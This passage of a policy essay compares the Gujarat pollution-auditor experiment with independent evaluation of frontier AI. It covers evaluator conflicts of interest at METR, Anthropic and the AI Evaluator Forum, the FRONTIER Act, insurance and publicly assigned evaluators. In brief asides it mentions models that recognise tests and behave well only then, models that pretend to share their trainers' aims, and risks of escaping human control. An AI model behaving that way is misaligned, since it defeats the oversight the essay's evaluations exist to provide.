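Pollution fell too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimated average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that were under the old rules, and it shrinks by a third or more if their readings are capped.

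Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change had an effect by itself. The changes probably also depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Even an auditor who fears a repeat reading has a reason to be lenient if the plant decides whether to rehire the firm.

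### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in ways that matter here.

Two competent engineers who sample emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a repeat check can reveal a bad measurement. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can clearly verify or refute. If two evaluators disagree about that risk, nobody can establish which one is wrong and cut that evaluator's pay. Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a grader could read a model's reasoning or how many planted examples a monitor catches.

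A lottery also needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and some of them specialise in different risks.

The Gujarat regulator could also act on the reports it read. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. No American official has comparable power to act against a frontier model after a bad evaluation, so better reports might do less to change what AI companies do.

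One weakness of the experiment has a parallel in AI. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, just as a model that recognises a test can behave well during it.

The main finding still holds. The auditors could lose their licences and had a legal duty to tell the truth, yet they still shaded their reports in favour of the plants that chose and paid them. Shading is probably easier in AI evaluation, which takes more judgement than measuring pollution.

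### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it?

The next table compares the two Gujarat systems with Anthropic's best-known arrangements.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can the company drop it? | Who controls future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Yes | The plant |
| Gujarat, new rules | A lottery | A central pool | No | A lottery, among willing certified firms |
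| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, with free use of models from the companies | No law prevents it | Anthropic |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for now | Depends on the contract | Anthropic |

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This removes the most obvious motive to please the companies. But METR says on its website that they have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The free tokens can be worth a lot of money, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation, and METR can't replace the access by paying for it.

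Accenture has the opposite problem. Anthropic pays for its work, but Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year. Even if it received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue over that period. Accenture could lose Anthropic as a client with little effect on its finances, though the loss might matter a great deal to the staff of Faculty. METR, by contrast, would lose much of what makes its research possible if the leading companies stopped giving it access.

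In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet the financial condition because of its size. METR's six researchers at Anthropic work on company hardware with company data, and embedded evaluators probably can't avoid this kind of operational dependence. A company would reduce it considerably by promising access for a fixed term that it could end early only for a security breach.

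Reuters reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Even if all the potential reviewers are honest, they may approach an assessment differently, and a company can invite the one whose approach it likes best.

METR has criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data that autumn and let it interview staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

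This record counts in favour of both organisations. But it comes from a period when Anthropic was eager to show that outsiders could check it, and readers can't tell from it what METR might have written if its access had been secure.

A second report from the same autumn shows why an evaluator's independence matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing.

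METR's published assessment leaves out most of the best evidence, so readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. They therefore need to know whether anyone who wrote the assessment had a reason to slant it. If METR had published the evidence, readers could have checked its reasoning and mostly ignored its ties.

### The evaluators' rules for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI has hired. The evaluators are therefore regulating themselves, and like the companies they assess, they know more than outsiders but have a conflict of interest.

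The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises the AEF-1 standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard requires that the company under evaluation not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers shareholdings and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

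Bak-Coleman objects that the standard:

- doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers
- requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them
- asks too little about relatives, friends and colleagues
- can't stop a company from using future access as leverage
- doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies.

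Medical and scientific journals have dealt with some of these problems for years. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing drug company join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, he writes, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer is literally correct, since job talks are not employment. He cites the disclosures section of METR's own assessment as his source for the talks, so the example is better evidence of a weak checklist than of concealment.

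Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't settle whether the evaluator should have worked on the assessment. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many reasonable people would trust it less. Evaluators who are discussing a job with a company could step aside from assessing it, as American officials must in similar situations.

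It's less clear which way such an evaluator would lean. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out. A finding that its research had doubled in speed was alarming to people worried about safety but possibly attractive to investors. Someone hoping to join the company and receive its shares might not have wanted a report that was more reassuring about safety.

Tom Cunningham joined METR after leaving OpenAI in 2025, and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Because Cunningham's parting message was critical, a reader might suspect him of a grudge as easily as of loyalty. Disclosing the job in the checklist would have let readers judge for themselves.

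Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o, among other things. He had no job at OpenAI to declare, but part of the study examined a model whose safety work he had contributed to.

The Goodfire example is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works as an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. OpenAI can look after its own interests here, since it chose Goodfire after the investment was public. The stake would matter more if Goodfire assessed Anthropic.

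### Donors and shared backgrounds

Bak-Coleman also argues that many of the forum's members belong to one network, in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a group called "Cleaner Futures" that evaluated BP and Shell with money from a charity funded by the oil companies' investors.

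The comparison with Cleaner Futures, which most people would rightly distrust, assumes that the AI donors want what investors normally want. Many of them, however, gave money because they feared that AI could be catastrophic, which might make the evaluators they fund too alarmed rather than too lenient. Their investments give them a reason to prefer leniency, though a donor with a large stake in Anthropic might also want evaluators to be tough on other companies. Finding out which motive has more influence would require comparing many evaluations, and there are too few so far.

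Shared funding and backgrounds are a clearer problem when a company wants several opinions. In Krishna and Morgan's model of advice, a second expert with the same bias as the first adds nothing. Agreement among METR, Apollo Research and Transluce about an AI model is weaker evidence the more their staff have trained together, read the same arguments and depended on the same few donors. Companies that admit several evaluators, as requested in the open letter, should therefore choose ones with different funders as well as different expertise.

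The evaluators have a good reply to some of these concerns, which is that very few people can do the work and most of them learned how at an AI company. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. People tend to learn this by working with frontier models. Using less skilled evaluators would also do harm, since evaluations already become less accurate as systems grow more complex, according to Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation and is quoted by NPR.

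If AEF-1 turned the 48-month period used by *PNAS* into a ban, an evaluation in December 2026 could not include anyone who had worked at a frontier company since about the time ChatGPT appeared. That would exclude most people with useful experience, and METR would lose much of what makes its work good.

But *PNAS* asks for disclosure, not a ban, and most of Bak-Coleman's other examples could be handled the same way. An evaluator can easily disclose where they worked in the last four years. Stepping aside during job talks is a greater burden, but it ends when the talks do. The shortage of experts is a good reason not to exclude former employees, but it hardly justifies keeping readers from knowing who they are.

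Funding without conflicts of interest is harder to find. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that "the problem, as always, is money", since evaluators need a viable business model. If evaluators shouldn't depend on AI companies or on people who made fortunes from them, the remaining sources are mostly taxpayers and compulsory fees.

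### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It is the most detailed American proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private bodies that Freedman and Hadfield want.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its IVO rules to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each company would have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment, including of models the company uses only internally. The IVO would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so that the company couldn't ask for a finished report to be softened before the department saw it.

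To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest, and require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. These rules could cover the donors and recent jobs that AEF-1 leaves out. A strict reading of independence might disqualify most of today's evaluators, and the department would have to decide how strict to be. Another government office would report every year on whether the IVOs were really independent.

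The company would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it. The bill forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result in a separate yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. But auditors paid a flat fee still have an incentive to be lenient if they want to be hired again, as the Gujarat auditors did. The section on IVOs doesn't stop a company from replacing one it finds too strict, though the department might add a rule that does.

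Under the bill, IVOs judge whether a company reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is partly a judgement about how much danger other people should accept, and the bill gives much of it to a private firm that the company picked.

If a licensed IVO wrongly approves a model and a catastrophe follows, the bill makes the IVO immune from lawsuits over the losses. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The department would still have to revoke the IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The immunity doesn't cover the company, but the company may be unable to pay for a large disaster.

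The immunity has a sensible purpose, since few organisations would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them a billion dollars. But a cap on liability would serve the same purpose and still give the IVO a financial reason to be careful. For example, Congress could make a negligent IVO pay back three years of fees.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea of licensed private regulators goes back to work by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI companies have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes, and a regulator that fails to achieve them can lose its licence.

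Dean Ball's version, which he calls private governance, is voluntary for the developer. A company that meets a private body's standards gets protection from some lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. California's SB 813 would have offered similar protection, but it failed in 2026, according to LawAI. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the idea.

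Supporters of these plans argue that private regulators would be closer to the technology than a government agency and quicker to update their standards, and they may well be right about speed. But Gujarat already had a competitive market of licensed auditors whom the government could strike off, and the auditors competed partly on leniency. Hadfield and Clark could reply that Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits, whereas their plan requires the government to check whether the private regulators achieve their goals. To do this for frontier AI, the government would need much of the expertise that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

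Checking outcomes is also slow when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. If a careless private regulator raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 3 percent, there is still about an 86 percent chance that no disaster happens in five years. The government would have little reason to revoke the regulator's licence during that time, and the regulator could undercut its more careful rivals.

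In regulatory markets, a private regulator that makes a bad mistake loses its licence and the income from it, and the company it regulates can still be sued. Under private governance, the people harmed bear some of the loss, because they can no longer recover it from the company that the private body approved.

### Insurers

The essay that LawAI republished proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the organisation judging the risk has its own capital at stake. Suppose a company must insure itself against $10 billion of damage, and an insurer thinks the chance of a full claim is 0.1 percent a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and sets its premium a little above that. If the true chance is 1 percent, claims will average $100 million a year, about $90 million more than the insurer collects. It therefore has a strong reason to estimate the risk accurately before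 it signs, and to charge less if the company improves its safeguards.

A company could still shop around for an insurer that took an optimistic view, but that insurer would be risking its own money. That makes it a big improvement on an auditor who gains a client by being lenient and loses nothing in a disaster.

An insurer's incentive stops at the policy limit. With a $10 billion policy, an accident that does $1 trillion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $10 billion. An insurer would therefore care a lot about cyberattacks that cost a few billion dollars, but hardly more about a disaster a hundred times worse. It would pay nothing for harms that leave nobody able to sue. Unlike a car insurer, it also has no long record of claims to learn from, and it would need expert evaluators with access to the models. Those might be the same few organisations that AI companies invite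 now, but they would be working for an insurer that wanted to hear about problems early.

### Assignment by a public body

The closest AI equivalent of Gujarat's new rules would be a public body that assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes the common fund but not the public body. Frontier companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This would stop any single company from paying its own evaluator. But the forum belongs to the companies, so they could still favour evaluators they were all comfortable with. It would be safer to charge companies a compulsory fee, like the ones that finance FINRA, and have a public body assign the evaluators.

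The European Union has some of the powers that independent evaluation requires. The AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would let evaluators use model weights, the systems that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. A company that disliked the evaluator could not end such an evaluation for that reason.

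When an evaluator is assigned in this way, nobody automatically loses money if the evaluator is wrong. The public body can give evaluators a financial reason to be right by paying more for accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did, but only on questions where somebody can check the answer. On other questions, it has to rely on evaluators who want to keep their reputations and have little to gain from leniency.

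| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who loses money if it wrongly approves a company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The company, from licensed IVOs | Victims and the company. The IVO can lose its licence but is almost immune from lawsuits |
| Regulatory markets | The company, from licensed private regulators | Victims and the company. The private regulator can lose its licence |
| Private governance | The company, if it opts in | Victims, where the company is protected from lawsuits. The private body can lose its licence |
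| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit, and victims beyond it |
| Public assignment | A public body | Victims and the company. The evaluator loses only if its pay depends on accuracy |

Some of these designs could be combined. For example, an insurer could cover a company while a public body chose the evaluators that both relied on. Fairly small changes could also bring the FRONTIER Act closer to the Gujarat system. The bill already lets the Commerce Department order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the department could use this power to recheck a random fifth of the claims that can be checked. Congress could have the department assign the IVOs and pay them from a compulsory fee.

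The department would then have the power that the bill gives to companies, and could misuse it. The removal of Collin Burns makes it plausible that an administration would send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic. A lottery among the qualified IVOs would prevent this even if there were only four of them, as long as politicians didn't decide which four qualified.
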